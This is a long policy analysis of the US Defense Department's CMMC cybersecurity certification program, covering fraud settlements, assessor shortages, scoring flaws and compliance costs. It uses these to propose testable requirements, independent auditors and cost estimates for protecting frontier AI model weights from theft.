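ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace settled for $13 million in November 2026. The Justice Department alleged that from November 2020 to October 2024 ILC Astrospace posted no assessment at all, while ILC Dover lacked an accurate one supported by a security plan. Consultants had told the companies in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that dozens of the required controls were missing. According to Legal 500, those findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21 if the companies had had the security plans needed to calculate a score. The second score would still have been 67 points below what is now the minimum.

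The government also alleged that the missing assessments made the companies ineligible for some of the work they received. If so, whoever awarded that work either did not check the database or ignored what it showed. The consultants' findings stayed private because nobody had to send them to the department. CMMC fixes this by having the results of outside assessments go straight into a government system. That feature is worth copying for AI, because a frontier developer can also hire skilled testers and keep their report to itself.

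The government learned of ILC's problems from its former director of cybersecurity, who sued under a law that lets insiders bring such cases and share the proceeds. He received $2.35 million. He also claimed that the company fired him for raising his concerns. ILC appears to have settled that claim for $180,000, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reported that ILC did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had resolved the issues before settling.

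Two other recent cases also began with whistleblowers. Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September to pay about $2 million over a single network in one business unit. In November, Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over alleged failures affecting 25 contracts or subcontracts with four agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) quotes the allegation that the company lacked "sufficient information regarding its systems". A company without that information cannot write an accurate security plan, so its score would be unreliable even if it completed the assessment honestly.

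These cases show that self-assessments can be badly wrong, but not how often. Arnold & Porter count 17 cybersecurity settlements since the Justice Department began its campaign in 2021, ten of them over the 110 requirements. The Pentagon estimates that some 74,000 companies will need Level 2. Ten settlements are far too few to estimate an error rate for that many companies, and they involve only companies that somebody had already reported or caught. Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases. The LOGZONE case was unusual because it came from the government's own assessment, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

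The department's assessors hold much better data. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest*, a vendor's summary of the 2024 rule, reports that they had assessed 357 companies but gives no scores. Comparing those companies' results with the scores they had posted beforehand would show how much self-assessments overstate security, and whether small companies do worse than large ones. If the assessors chose the companies for their importance rather than at random, the results would not represent every contractor, but they would still be far more informative than the settlements.

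### Whether certified companies lose less data

An accurate score is useful only if companies that score well are harder to steal from. The settlements don't show whether they are, because the government did not identify a breach at ILC and the Honeywell settlement did not depend on one. GAO's 2026 review of CMMC covered the department's planning, staff training, help for small companies and the accreditation body's preparations, but not breach rates. CMMC plausibly reduces breaches among certified companies, but this is unproven.

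It is also early to expect an answer. The department published the current program rule in October 2024, so almost every certificate is less than about two years old. The exceptions belong to companies that carried over a perfect score from an earlier government assessment.

A useful study would start with the incident reports that contractors already have to send the Pentagon. Researchers would match each report to the company's certification status on the day the intruder got in, which may be months before anyone noticed. They would compare companies of similar size and type of work, since certified companies may differ from the rest in ways that also attract attackers.

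Better security may also produce more incident reports. A certified company that keeps logs and reviews them will discover intrusions that a careless company misses, so certification could appear to cause breaches. Researchers could avoid this by counting only intrusions that outsiders discover, such as those intelligence agencies find while watching a foreign group. Or they could have the same team try to break into certified and uncertified companies, with permission, and count how often it succeeds.

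The study would also need many companies. Suppose 2 percent of uncertified companies and 1 percent of certified ones suffer a detectable intrusion each year. A one-year comparison would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The Defense Department has enough contractors for this.

Because there are only a few frontier developers and hardly any known weight thefts, no realistic study of breaches could show whether a weight-security certificate works. The evidence would have to come from staged attempts to steal the weights, which is another reason to write requirements that an assessor can test by trying to get around them.

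### Why the total misleads for weights

CMMC partly addresses the problem with adding up points by not letting 5-point requirements stay open, so a company cannot make up for missing access controls with good paperwork. But some of the requirements CMMC treats as minor would be among the most important for securing weights.

Controlling where CUI may flow, dividing duties so that one person cannot easily do harm alone, protecting stored CUI, and protecting backups are each worth one point. If the weights counted as CUI, a developer could fail only these four requirements, score 106 and hold conditional status for 180 days. During that time, a storage engineer might be the only person in charge of a poorly protected backup of the model. Copying a 1-terabyte model at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

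The low values make sense for a machine shop, where a leaked backup might contain a few hundred drawings and other controls still limit who can reach them. A backup of a frontier model, however, contains the whole product. Level 3 has similar gaps, since penetration testing and system isolation are not among the seven requirements that must be met immediately.

Even with better point values, a total score would mislead. Suppose a thief has ten independent ways to reach the weights, and a developer earns a point for each one that has no more than a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a year. Developer A cuts nine of them to 0.1 percent but leaves the tenth at 40 percent. Developer B leaves all ten at 2 percent. A scores nine out of ten, and B scores zero. Yet A's chance of losing its weights is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.6, or about 41 percent, while B's is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

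Requiring a perfect result instead would go too far. An unmet requirement does not always give a thief a way in, because another control may still stop them. This is why RAND asks for independent layers of defense. A developer that could lose its certificate over a missing visitor log would also have a strong reason to hide small failures.

It would be better to assess each route to the weights separately. The assessor would list the routes, starting with the 38 in RAND's catalog, and record which barriers a thief would have to defeat on each. The developer's result would be its weakest route, not an average. A missing barrier would matter a great deal where it was the only one and much less where two others remained. This is harder than adding up points, and assessors would sometimes disagree about whether two barriers are independent, although two controlled by the same administrator are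 not.

CMMC's lenient treatment of exceptions would also have to change. If a developer's hardware cannot encrypt the weights while a model runs, describing the problem in a security plan does not protect the weights. The assessor should record the weakness as open until the developer adds another barrier or moves the weights elsewhere. The deadline for closing a serious weakness should be closer to one day than to CMMC's 180 days, because a developer can take a copy of the weights offline quickly even when the permanent repair is slow.

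### Three requirements an assessor could test

The table gives a draft requirement for each of CMMC's three main gaps in protecting weights, along with the evidence an assessor would want. The tests use a dummy model file of the same size and format as the real one, so the assessor never needs access to the weights.

| Draft requirement | Documents and records | Interviews | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
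| Where staff run their own code on the weights, outgoing data totals no more than 1 percent of the weights' size in any 12 months. A device that no single administrator can reconfigure enforces the limit. | A diagram of every outside connection; the device's settings; monthly totals of outgoing data | Two network administrators, separately, on how someone could raise the limit | Send more random data than the remaining allowance over each connection, including those for remote maintenance |
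| Elsewhere, nobody can read the weights directly. Making any copy requires approval from two people, neither of whom reports to the other. | Accounts with permission to read the files, taken from the storage system itself; records of every copy and approval | Storage engineers and the people who approve copies | Have a storage engineer try to open and copy the dummy file; match every stored copy to an approval |
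| The weights are decrypted only inside processors that have first proved that they are running software the developer approved. | The list of approved software; the rules for releasing decryption keys | Staff who approve software and manage keys | Request a key from a machine running altered software; search the memory of a machine running the dummy model for a planted pattern |

For a 1-terabyte model, the limit on outgoing data would be 10 gigabytes a year. At that rate, sending out a copy compressed to a tenth of its original size would take ten years. Testing the limit with random data is quick, because 10 gigabytes takes 80 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. Random data is useful because a filter that only recognizes the model's file format would let it through. The test also uses up the allowance, so the developer has to reset the device, and the assessor can watch whether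 the reset takes two people.

Developers would probably object to the 1 percent limit. Split among 50 researchers, it allows each about 200 megabytes a year, which is plenty for written notes but may be too little for charts and experiment logs. A designer could raise the limit if developers showed with transfer records that it stopped useful work. The limit covers only network traffic, so CMMC's existing control on removable media, a 5-point requirement, would have to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

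The requirement on reading and copying the weights depends on a complete list of copies. If one copy in 20 lacked an approval, an assessor who picked 20 copies at random would miss every unapproved one about 36 percent of the time, so software should check every copy. The assessor should also look at how people approve requests, since approvals granted within seconds suggest that nobody read the requests. These checks would not catch two approvers working together to steal the weights.

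The requirement for weights in use is the hardest to meet. It relies on processors that can prove what software they are running before they receive a key, and current chips that do this have the weaknesses the SL5 Task Force identified. The test would show whether an administrator could read the weights through software, but not whether someone with physical access to the chip could extract them, which would take a specialist laboratory to investigate. RAND introduces this protection at SL4, so a certificate aimed at SL3 could omit the requirement at first. The developer would still have to record this route to the weights as open and say which other barriers protect them.

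## Choosing who checks a frontier AI developer

Who runs these tests affects how far anyone can trust the results. For CMMC, the Defense Department chose private firms that contractors hire themselves. That arrangement suits a program with tens of thousands of companies to check much better than one with about ten.

### A market of private assessors

The Cyber AB, the nonprofit accreditation body, has been building a supply of assessors since 2020. GAO describes the Cyber AB's contract with the department as "no-cost", so the department doesn't pay for the work. The Cyber AB authorizes the assessment firms (C3PAOs), publishes the procedure they follow, enforces a code of conduct, and rules on appeals that a firm and its customer cannot settle themselves.

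A firm that wants authorization must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own network by the department's assessors at DIBCAC. About four in five of the firms are small businesses. The Cyber AB (2026) cites them as proof that a small company can meet the 110 requirements, though it acknowledges that some candidates failed.

Individual assessors qualify separately from the firms that employ them. A trainee first becomes a certified professional, who may join an assessment only under a certified assessor's supervision, and can then become a certified assessor. Leading a team requires five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing. Until December 2025, a subsidiary of the Cyber AB handled the training and exams. That work then began moving to ISACA, a professional association, so that one organization would authorize the firms and another would certify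 their employees.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar anyone who has helped a company prepare for an assessment from taking part in that company's assessment for three years. That stops consultants from grading their own work, but the contractor still chooses and pays the assessor. The Cyber AB considers this choice an advantage, because a contractor can hire a firm "without having to fill out a government form". But contractors can also shop around, so a firm known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one. The Cyber AB can discipline a firm for passing companies it should fail, but only if it learns that this has happened.

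### A hundred firms and 80,000 companies

Estimates of how many companies need an outside assessment vary. The department's own percentages imply about 70,000 of its 200,000 suppliers, and PreVeil, which sells compliance software, uses a figure of about 80,000. Payam Pourkhomami, who runs the IT firm OSIbeyond, put the number at 100,000 in an interview for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), and guessed that 1 percent of those companies had a certificate.

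The supply of assessors was growing when the department suspended the audits. GAO got the December figures from department officials, and the August figures come from the Cyber AB.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment firms | 92 | Over 110 |
| Certified assessors | 633 | Over 1,100 |
| Certified professionals | 1,339 | Over 2,000 |

Between early 2025 and August 2026, the firms issued about 2,000 Level 2 certificates, enough for 2.5 percent of 80,000 companies. At the same average pace, certifying the rest would take nearly 60 years.

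The pace of assessments would have increased, but it was still far below what was needed. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors can form about 367 teams. Certifying 80,000 companies every three years takes about 26,700 assessments a year, or 73 per team, which is one every five days, counting weekends.

The Cyber AB says it would have had enough assessors by the end of 2028. Their number grew by about 58 a month between December and August. At that rate, there would have been about 2,700 by the end of 2028, and each team would have needed to finish about 30 assessments a year. Teams could conceivably do that if nearly all certified assessors did the work full time. But many contractors would have needed certificates from November 2026, two years before the Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors.

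Advisers interviewed by Host in May reported long waits and thought the program needed thousands of assessors. No average waiting time appears to be public.

The government caused some of the delay. In December 2025, 14 would-be assessment firms were waiting for DIBCAC to examine them, and another 14 had passed but were not yet authorized. Individual assessors must also clear a federal background investigation, which the Cyber AB complains takes several months, even though assessors rarely see controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Cyber AB wants to replace the investigation with a commercial one and cut the minimum team from three assessors to two. Smaller teams alone would reduce each team's load from 73 assessments a year to about 48.

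### GAO's warning and the department's reply

GAO's March 2026 review named three factors outside the department's control that could undermine CMMC:

- the private sector might not train enough assessors
- companies might leave defense work because of the cost
- NIST might change the underlying standard, as it did in 2024, and the Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that they could need up to a year to update courses and exams afterward

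Officials told GAO that they had not documented these factors because they could not control them and did not know they were supposed to document them. They planned to rely on waivers. But under the department's January 2025 waiver memo, waivers are inappropriate where the work requires contractors with security clearances, so those contractors' suppliers would have needed certificates no matter how long the queue was.

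The department's buyers were not ready either. By September 2025, 267 of them had finished the introductory course on CMMC. The program office wanted about 113,000 people, or 70 percent of the target group, to finish it within a year of the launch.

Davies, the chief information officer, signed the department's reply, which GAO printed with its report. She accepted the recommendation and also promised to examine whether CMMC's requirements actually reduce risk, which GAO had not asked for. The July suspension then ended the assessor shortage by removing the demand for assessors, and it left the department much less to examine in the promised analysis.

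For AI, the year needed to update assessor training would probably be the most serious problem. Developers replace their best models within months, and the attacks on them change too. Assessors who take a year to learn a new requirement would spend much of their time checking the old one.

### When there are ten companies to check

If the requirement covered ten frontier developers and each got a full assessment every year, ten teams of three could assess them all at once, so there would be no queue.

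Finding 30 suitable people is harder. A CMMC assessor typically knows office networks, cloud accounts and occasionally machine tools. A training cluster connects thousands of specialized chips over its own fast network and runs software that the developer may have written itself. Whoever checks it must judge whether data can bypass a device that limits outgoing data, or whether someone could fake a chip's proof of the software it is running. Most people who can do that work for the developers, their cloud and chip suppliers, or intelligence agencies.

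Some knowledge of how states break into networks is also classified. An assessor without a clearance could check that the developer installed the listed defenses, but might not know which ones a particular foreign intelligence service has learned to get past.

The Cyber AB's case against long background investigations is weaker for assessors of frontier AI developers. An assessor who visits a machine shop may never see a sensitive drawing, but the working notes from a weight-security assessment would amount to a list of the best ways to steal the model, which would make the assessor a target. Vetting these assessors properly is worth a one-time wait of a few months for perhaps 50 people.

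Assessors become less independent as they have fewer customers. If 110 firms share 80,000 contractors, each has about 730 customers and would lose about 0.1 percent of its business if one left. If three firms share ten developers, each would lose between a quarter and a third of that work if one left, so it would hesitate to fail a customer. The obvious remedy is for the government to assign assessors and rotate them every few years, whoever pays. A single team that examined all ten developers could also compare them, which nobody can do when each developer has its own auditor.

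### Five candidates

Letting developers check themselves would be the quickest option, and CMMC relies on it for now, but it would probably give poor results. The Cyber AB found its own self-assessments less rigorous than the practice assessment it then bought and the official one that followed. It attributes this to staff worrying that management will see each reported gap as their own failure. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors doubted their self-assessment scores even as those scores reached a record high. Security staff at a developer rushing to release a model would face the same pressure not to report gaps.

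The table compares five outside checkers for a frontier developer. The ratings are judgments based on what each has done elsewhere.

| Who checks | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private assessment firms | Good on the 110 requirements, thin on AI clusters and state attackers | Weak if the developer picks the firm | Fast for ordinary requirements; months to train and clear people for the rest | About 2,000 certificates, with no evidence yet on thefts |
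| DIBCAC | Good on the 110 requirements and the only body assigned to Level 3; would need AI specialists | Takes no fee from the developer, but works for a customer that wants the model | Manageable for ten companies | Hundreds of assessments, some of which exposed wildly inflated scores |
| The agency that oversees cleared firms | Strong on staff vetting and foreign ownership, weaker on clusters | Takes no fee and can withdraw a clearance | Slow, because clearances take time | Decades of inspections, with large gaps in coverage |
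| A team of skilled attackers | Best at showing whether a theft would work | Depends on who employs the attackers | Weeks for a test, after longer planning | Long use at nuclear plants |
| Auditors the developer hires | Whatever the developer chooses to buy | Weakest | Fastest | Little so far on weight security |

DIBCAC's main weakness is that it was not built to assess large numbers of companies. The Cyber AB praises its work but calls a government audit service for the whole defense industry infeasible. That objection would not apply to ten AI companies. But the Defense Department wants to use these models quickly and could pressure its own assessors to approve them. DIBCAC belongs to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which answers to the under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey. He and Davies announced the suspension together. An assessment team for AI would be safer if it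 reported to someone who does not buy models.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees companies that hold classified information. It examines who owns and runs a company, arranges staff clearances and inspects facilities, and a company that loses its clearance loses its classified work. This oversight addresses the threat CMMC handles worst, employees who already have access. But the agency's powers concern classified information, and weights trained for commercial customers are not classified. Its coverage has also been patchy. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the agency's predecessor had failed to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016.

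Nuclear plants offer the best model for testing security against a specified attacker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, defines the attackers that each plant must be able to defeat and keeps the details secret. At least once every three years, a mock force attacks each plant while the commission's inspectors judge the defense. RAND's security levels could define the attacker for AI developers. At SL3, for example, the testers would have the budget and skills of a criminal syndicate and the help of one dishonest employee, and would try to steal a dummy copy of the weights.

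It also matters who employs the testers. In 2004 the nuclear industry picked Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for its security tests, although the company also guarded about half the plants being tested. A developer that chose its own mock attackers could raise similar doubts about their independence. Even an honest test may last only a few weeks, while a foreign intelligence service can spend years on one target and can bribe or threaten people, which testers cannot do.

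The White House favors auditors the developer hires. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) shows how much the accord depends on the companies, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois's audit law also has the developer hire its auditor, but it makes the audit a legal requirement.

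This resembles how companies buy audits of their accounts. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* describes a September memo that directs the Defense Department to accept independent accounting firms' certification of contractors' business systems in place of its own reviews. Within a few months, the department stopped requiring company-paid CMMC assessors and embraced company-paid accountants. It treated them differently partly because accounting firms are plentiful and CMMC assessors are not. Accountants also work to standards that regulators have enforced for decades, and bad accounts usually come to light eventually, while the theft of model weights may not.

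None of the five options is good enough alone. For a handful of developers, a government-led team with specialists borrowed from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories looks best for checking the controls around the weights, including by trying to break through them. Private firms could go on checking the ordinary requirements, which they know well and which need no classified knowledge. The main objection is staffing. Developers pay far more than the government, and if the team lost its specialists, its work would decline into the kind of checklist review it was meant to replace.

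### A check on one day in three years

Davies's complaint about point-in-time certificates still needs an answer, whoever does the checking. Leslie Beavers, the department's former principal deputy chief information officer, also asked for accountability in "more of a continuous fashion" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*.

Chris Golden, a board member of CMMC's accreditation body, pointed out that a company's leadership and operations could change completely within the three years a certificate lasts, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The body was then looking for a partner to monitor contractors continuously.

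If a safeguard fails at a random moment in the three-year cycle and only the next assessment would reveal it, the gap stays open for 18 months on average. With monthly checks, the average is about two weeks. The senior official's yearly statement of compliance shortens that time only if someone at the company has checked the safeguard.

The current rules also discourage improvement, because a certified company that makes a significant change to its network must pay for a complete new assessment. The Cyber AB proposes that assessors check only what has changed. An AI developer would need this approach, since its clusters grow, its software changes weekly, and a three-year certificate would outlast several generations of models. Full reassessments after every change would never end, and a certificate that ignored the changes would soon be out of date.

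Some of the controls that matter most for weights can be measured constantly. A device that limits outgoing data already counts it. The storage system has a list of the accounts that can read the weights, and the approval system records who approved each copy. A developer could send these records to the assessor every minute instead of showing them once a year.

The developer could also falsify the sensor readings, so the assessor should control the sensor or at least hold the key that signs them. The feed is a connection out of the protected network, and a thief might use it. At one kilobyte a minute, the feed would send about 526 megabytes a year, roughly 5 percent of the 10 gigabytes that a 1 percent limit allows for a 1-terabyte model. The reports would therefore fit within the limit, provided that they run in one direction only and count toward it. The SL5 Task Force has drafted a design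 for a network with no outside connections. That network could not send reports, so an inspector would have to collect the records in person.

### What automated attacks miss

The suspension revived interest in a cheaper kind of continuous check, software that attacks a company's network and reports how far it got. The National Security Agency already offers this testing for free. According to GAO, more than 500 companies were using the agency's automated penetration testing in August 2025, and over 1,300 had the agency scan the internet-facing parts of their networks.

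In November, Terrence McGraw considered whether automated attacks that use AI could be a faster, cheaper substitute for outside assessment, and rejected the idea in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance*. GAO's description of the existing tools supports him. It found that the agency's services help companies meet only part of some CMMC requirements.

An automated attack is very good at finding an unpatched server or a reused password, and it will try thousands of accounts where a human assessor might try one. It cannot show whether the company screened a new employee, escorts its visitors, or has anyone reading the logs. It also attacks only the systems it is pointed at, so a forgotten backup outside the boundary is never tested. A storage engineer who copies the weights with valid permission would not register as an intrusion.

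A clean result is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a usable route to the weights exists, and that the software would find it 30 percent of the time. One clean test lowers the chance that a route exists only to about 41 percent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). Ten independent clean tests would bring it below 3 percent, but ten runs of the same program are not independent, because it tends to miss the same things each time. Human teams with different habits are more useful than daily runs of one tool, although daily runs are still the best way to catch a safeguard that worked yesterday and has since broken.

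These tools will improve as AI does, and models are already strong at finding software flaws. The Cyber AB's position is that AI may assist an assessor but may not decide alone whether a company passes, which it bases on the international standard for inspection bodies, revised in 2026. The Cyber AB has a financial interest in this position because its income comes from human assessors, but the position still holds for model weights because someone has to be accountable for the verdict. The AI industry also has a specific problem, which is that the most capable attacking model may belong to the developer under test. An assessor who used that model would be relying on the developer for evidence and revealing the developer's weaknesses to its own system.

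Even the proposals to cut back CMMC's audits would still require a frontier developer to be audited. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI*, from a firm that sells assessments, would keep independent checks for the information whose loss would do the most damage and accept monitoring data as evidence for the rest. PreVeil would let small companies assess themselves, with real penalties for false claims, and keep outside assessors for larger ones. Frontier developers are large companies, and losing their weights would do about as much damage as losing anything a contractor holds.

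## Estimating the cost and deciding who pays

Cost was the main reason the Defense Department gave for suspending CMMC's outside audits. Official estimates of what Level 2 costs a small company range from $37,196 to $593,800. They differ mostly because they include different expenses, and anyone estimating the cost of securing model weights would also have to decide which expenses to include.

### Two official prices for one certificate

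When it published the final program rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that a small company with an outside audit would spend $104,670 over three years. The audit fee is based on three assessors working 40 hours each at $260.28 an hour. Most of the rest pays for the company's director and an outside IT firm to gather evidence and attend the assessment. The department left out the cost of the security systems themselves because contractors had to have them by the end of 2017. It also assumed that every company passes on the first attempt.

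On the day of the suspension, the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) announced much larger figures, saying total compliance costs "can reach" about $593,800 per certification with an outside audit and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. The announcement does not break down these totals, and it is unclear whether they include three years of upkeep.

| Cost to a small company over three years | With an outside audit | With a self-assessment |
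|---|---|---|
| Assessor's fee | $31,234 | None |
| Preparing, taking part and reporting | $69,059 | $32,819 |
| Three yearly affirmations | $4,377 | $4,377 |
| New systems and repairs | Left out | Left out |
| Yearly upkeep | Left out | Left out |
| **Department's total** | **$104,670** | **$37,196** |
| SBA's total | $593,800 | $388,600 |
| Gap between the two | $489,130 | $351,404 |

The self-assessment column gives the best clue to the missing items. A company that assesses itself pays no audit fee, so the $351,404 gap is probably mostly new systems and upkeep. If half of it were upkeep, the company would spend about $176,000 once and $59,000 a year after that. That split is only an illustration, but the actual split matters because the one-time spending would not recur when the company renewed its certificate.

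Both kinds of company must meet the same 110 requirements, so the security work should cost about the same for each. That leaves $137,726 of the larger gap unexplained. If assessors' fees accounted for all of it, they would be more than five times the department's estimate. Other likely causes are consultants, failed first attempts, and repairs that a company would skip without an outside assessment.

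The smaller of SBA's figures weakens the case for the suspension. By SBA's numbers, a company that no longer needs an outside audit saves at most $205,200, or about 35 percent of its compliance cost. The other 65 percent comes from requirements that the suspension left in force.

Lyndon Lattie, whose company SmartCert has five people, told the House subcommittee in November that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make the necessary repairs, according to MeriTalk. The department's figures for the first two items come to about $100,000, which leaves roughly $100,000 for repairs. The quote works out to about $40,000 per employee and doesn't appear to include upkeep. It is only one quote, but it is about twice the department's estimate and a third of SBA's.

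### Whether the security work counts

The department had a fair argument for leaving the cost of the security work out of its estimate. A contractor that promised in 2017 to meet the requirements has been charging the government as though it had met them, so a rule that checks compliance did not create the expense. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly notes that some critics confuse the price of an audit with the larger cost of meeting the standard.

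But many companies had not done the work. Federal News Network's *The CMMC readiness gap* (2026), an industry commentary, reports that in dozens of reviews of small and medium-sized suppliers, scores based on evidence averaged 133 points below the companies' own scores. Even at five points per requirement, a gap that size means a company had wrongly counted at least 27 requirements as met. Companies that ask for such a review may be weaker than most. CSIS cites a 2022 review by the department's Inspector General that found violations at all ten research contractors it examined.

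The department's argument also doesn't fit every company. CSIS reports that prime contractors increasingly demand Level 2 from subcontractors whose work does not currently involve CUI, in case it does later. For those subcontractors, the entire cost is new. Someone deciding whether to require outside audits should count only the cost the audits add, which is $67,474 on the department's figures and $205,200 on SBA's, but a machine shop deciding whether to bid needs to know the full cost.

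The Defense Department expected most companies to need only Level 1, which it priced at $5,977 a year for a small company. It estimated that the contract rule affects more than 337,000 companies, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's bulletin *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*.

### How many suppliers left

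SBA said in its announcement that CMMC had caused "many firms to leave or consider leaving" defense work, but it didn't say how many had left and how many were only considering it. Suppliers told Reuters earlier in 2026 that they were reconsidering defense work because of long waits for audits and compliance costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars (report carried by CNA, 2026). Allison Giddens, the Georgia manufacturer, warned Congress that the industry could lose specialists such as heat-treatment shops. These accounts of pressure are credible, but they don't show how many companies quit.

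The industry figures have the opposite problem, because the survey they come from could only reach companies still in the market. It was run by Redspin, a firm that sells assessments. MeriTalk reported that 20.3 percent of respondents had paused spending on certification after the suspension and 3.1 percent had cut it. Between 75.4 and 84.4 percent reported no change, depending on the category of cybersecurity spending. The answers still fit SBA's numbers in one respect, since most of the spending continued without the audits.

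The department already has data that could produce a better count. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, it awarded contracts and orders containing the main cybersecurity clause to an average of 31,338 companies a year, of which 23,475 were small. Researchers could count how many of those small companies stopped receiving such work after CMMC began in November 2025, and compare their rate of leaving with that of small companies whose contracts lack the clause. The comparison would miss subcontractors, who have no contract with the department and may be the most likely to leave. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the government also asked contractors in July to name their five biggest cost drivers and the controls that cost the most for the least security. Those answers could support an itemized estimate to replace SBA's totals.

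### Putting the cost into the price

How a contractor recovers compliance costs depends on the contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays allowable expenses, so the contractor can charge some security costs directly and include shared ones in overhead. Under a fixed-price contract, it has to estimate the cost in advance and include it in the bid. CSIS reports that contractors asked the Defense Department to declare reassessment costs reimbursable and that the department declined.

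Fixed-price contracts are becoming more common. An executive order of 30 April 2026 made them the default across the executive branch. According to Holland & Knight, a department memo in September kept cost-reimbursement contracts for research and development of major systems and allowed them elsewhere only as an exception.

Recovering the cost through prices works best for a large company with steady defense sales. SBA's figure of $593,800 comes to about $198,000 a year over three years. To recover that, a shop with $3 million in annual defense sales would have to raise its prices by 6.6 percent, while a competitor with $60 million in sales and the same cost would need 0.3 percent. A larger company pays more, but not in proportion to its sales. The department estimated that an outside audit would cost a larger company $117,768 over three years, only about an eighth more than it would cost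 a small one.

A company bidding for its first defense contract is in the worst position, because it has to pay for certification before it knows whether it will win. Suppose certification costs $200,000, the company makes a 10 percent profit on the contract, and it has a one in four chance of winning. The contract would have to be worth $8 million for the expected profit to cover certification. A subcontractor also needs the prime contractor to accept a higher price, and a company already committed to a fixed price has to absorb the cost until the contract ends.

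CSIS proposes ten-year government loans, which companies could repay through their contract rates, and points to grants in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon. Loans would spread out the payments but would not help a company that borrows and then wins no contracts, so grants suit first-time bidders better. Reducing what a small company has to protect, for example by confining sensitive data to an enclave, would be cheaper still. However, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Comment Letter CMMC Program Proposed Rule* (2024) complained that the department gave no clear guidance on building enclaves.

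### What securing weights would cost

There is no established, sound estimate of what it would cost a frontier developer to meet RAND's SL3, SL4 or SL5. The closest official figures are for CMMC Level 3, the only level where the department included the cost of new security work, because contractors were not already required to do it. It estimated that meeting the 24 additional requirements would cost a company that is not small a one-time $21.1 million plus $4.12 million a year. Over three years, that is about $33.5 million, or an average of $11.2 million a year. The Level 3 assessment adds only $44,445 to the cost of the Level 2 audit.

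The department's specialists based these numbers on their judgment, not on records of what companies had spent. A frontier developer's computing clusters are also far larger than a typical contractor's network, and the 24 requirements fall short of SL3. Even so, $11.2 million is 1 percent of annual revenue for a developer taking in about $1.1 billion, and the largest developers take in many times that. If the work cost 20 times as much, it would be 1 percent of annual revenue for a developer taking in about $22 billion.

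Audits would be cheap too. The department assumes that auditing a larger contractor takes five assessors a week each. If a frontier developer needed ten specialists for 500 hours each, at twice the department's assumed hourly rate, the audit would cost about $2.6 million. Annual audits of ten developers would cost about $26 million a year.

The larger costs are likely to come from slower work and lost sales. If a developer had 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and tighter access to the weights took up 5 percent of their time, the loss would be $50 million a year. These figures are assumptions, and the real loss could be much smaller if researchers adapt their tools. A delayed release could cost more. If a new model would bring in $200 million a week, a two-week delay would postpone $400 million in sales, most of which would arrive later unless customers moved to a competitor.

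At SL4, the cost also grows with sales. For a 1-terabyte model, RAND suggests capping each environment's output at 50 gigabytes a year. Under that cap, a service producing a billion tokens a day would need 30 environments, each with its own copy of the weights and its own hardware. A service producing 100 times as many tokens would need nearly 3,000. The 30 environments together could release 1,500 gigabytes a year, more than the whole model, so a thief who controlled all of them could still take it. For a widely sold model, the developer would probably have to choose between a looser cap and fewer customers.

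Under the SL5 Task Force's design, a model kept at SL5 would have no outside connections, so it could not serve outside customers. The cost of this protection would include whatever the developer could have earned by selling access, minus the value of using the model internally. Only the developer has the figures to calculate that.

A usable estimate for any of these levels would have to cover:

- buildings, network equipment and chips, including hardware the developer replaces early
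- security staff and the vetting of everyone with access
- researchers' lost time and delays to new models
- sales lost to limits on outgoing data or on where copies may be kept
- computing power lost to encryption and isolation
- assessments, staged thefts and repairs afterward
- upkeep, since both models and attacks change every year

An estimate would also have to state its baseline, which is where the two CMMC estimates differed. For example, the two-person approval that Anthropic says it already requires for access to its weights is part of the total cost of its security but not of the additional cost of a rule requiring it. The estimate should give both figures, because developers will tend to quote the total cost and the government the additional cost.

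### Which AI organizations resemble machine shops

The small-supplier objection is strong when an organization must pay a large fixed cost to do a small amount of work. Frontier developers are not in that position, but several other organizations that a broad rule might cover could be.

| Organization | How strong the objection is | A cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up training its own models | Weak at the frontier, strong for ordinary models | Exempt models that are not worth stealing |
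| University | Strong | Let researchers use the model on the developer's servers |
| Cloud host | Weak for the largest, moderate for small ones | Count one assessment of a secure site for every developer using it |
| Company adapting someone else's model | Strong if it must hold the weights | Adapt the model on the developer's servers |

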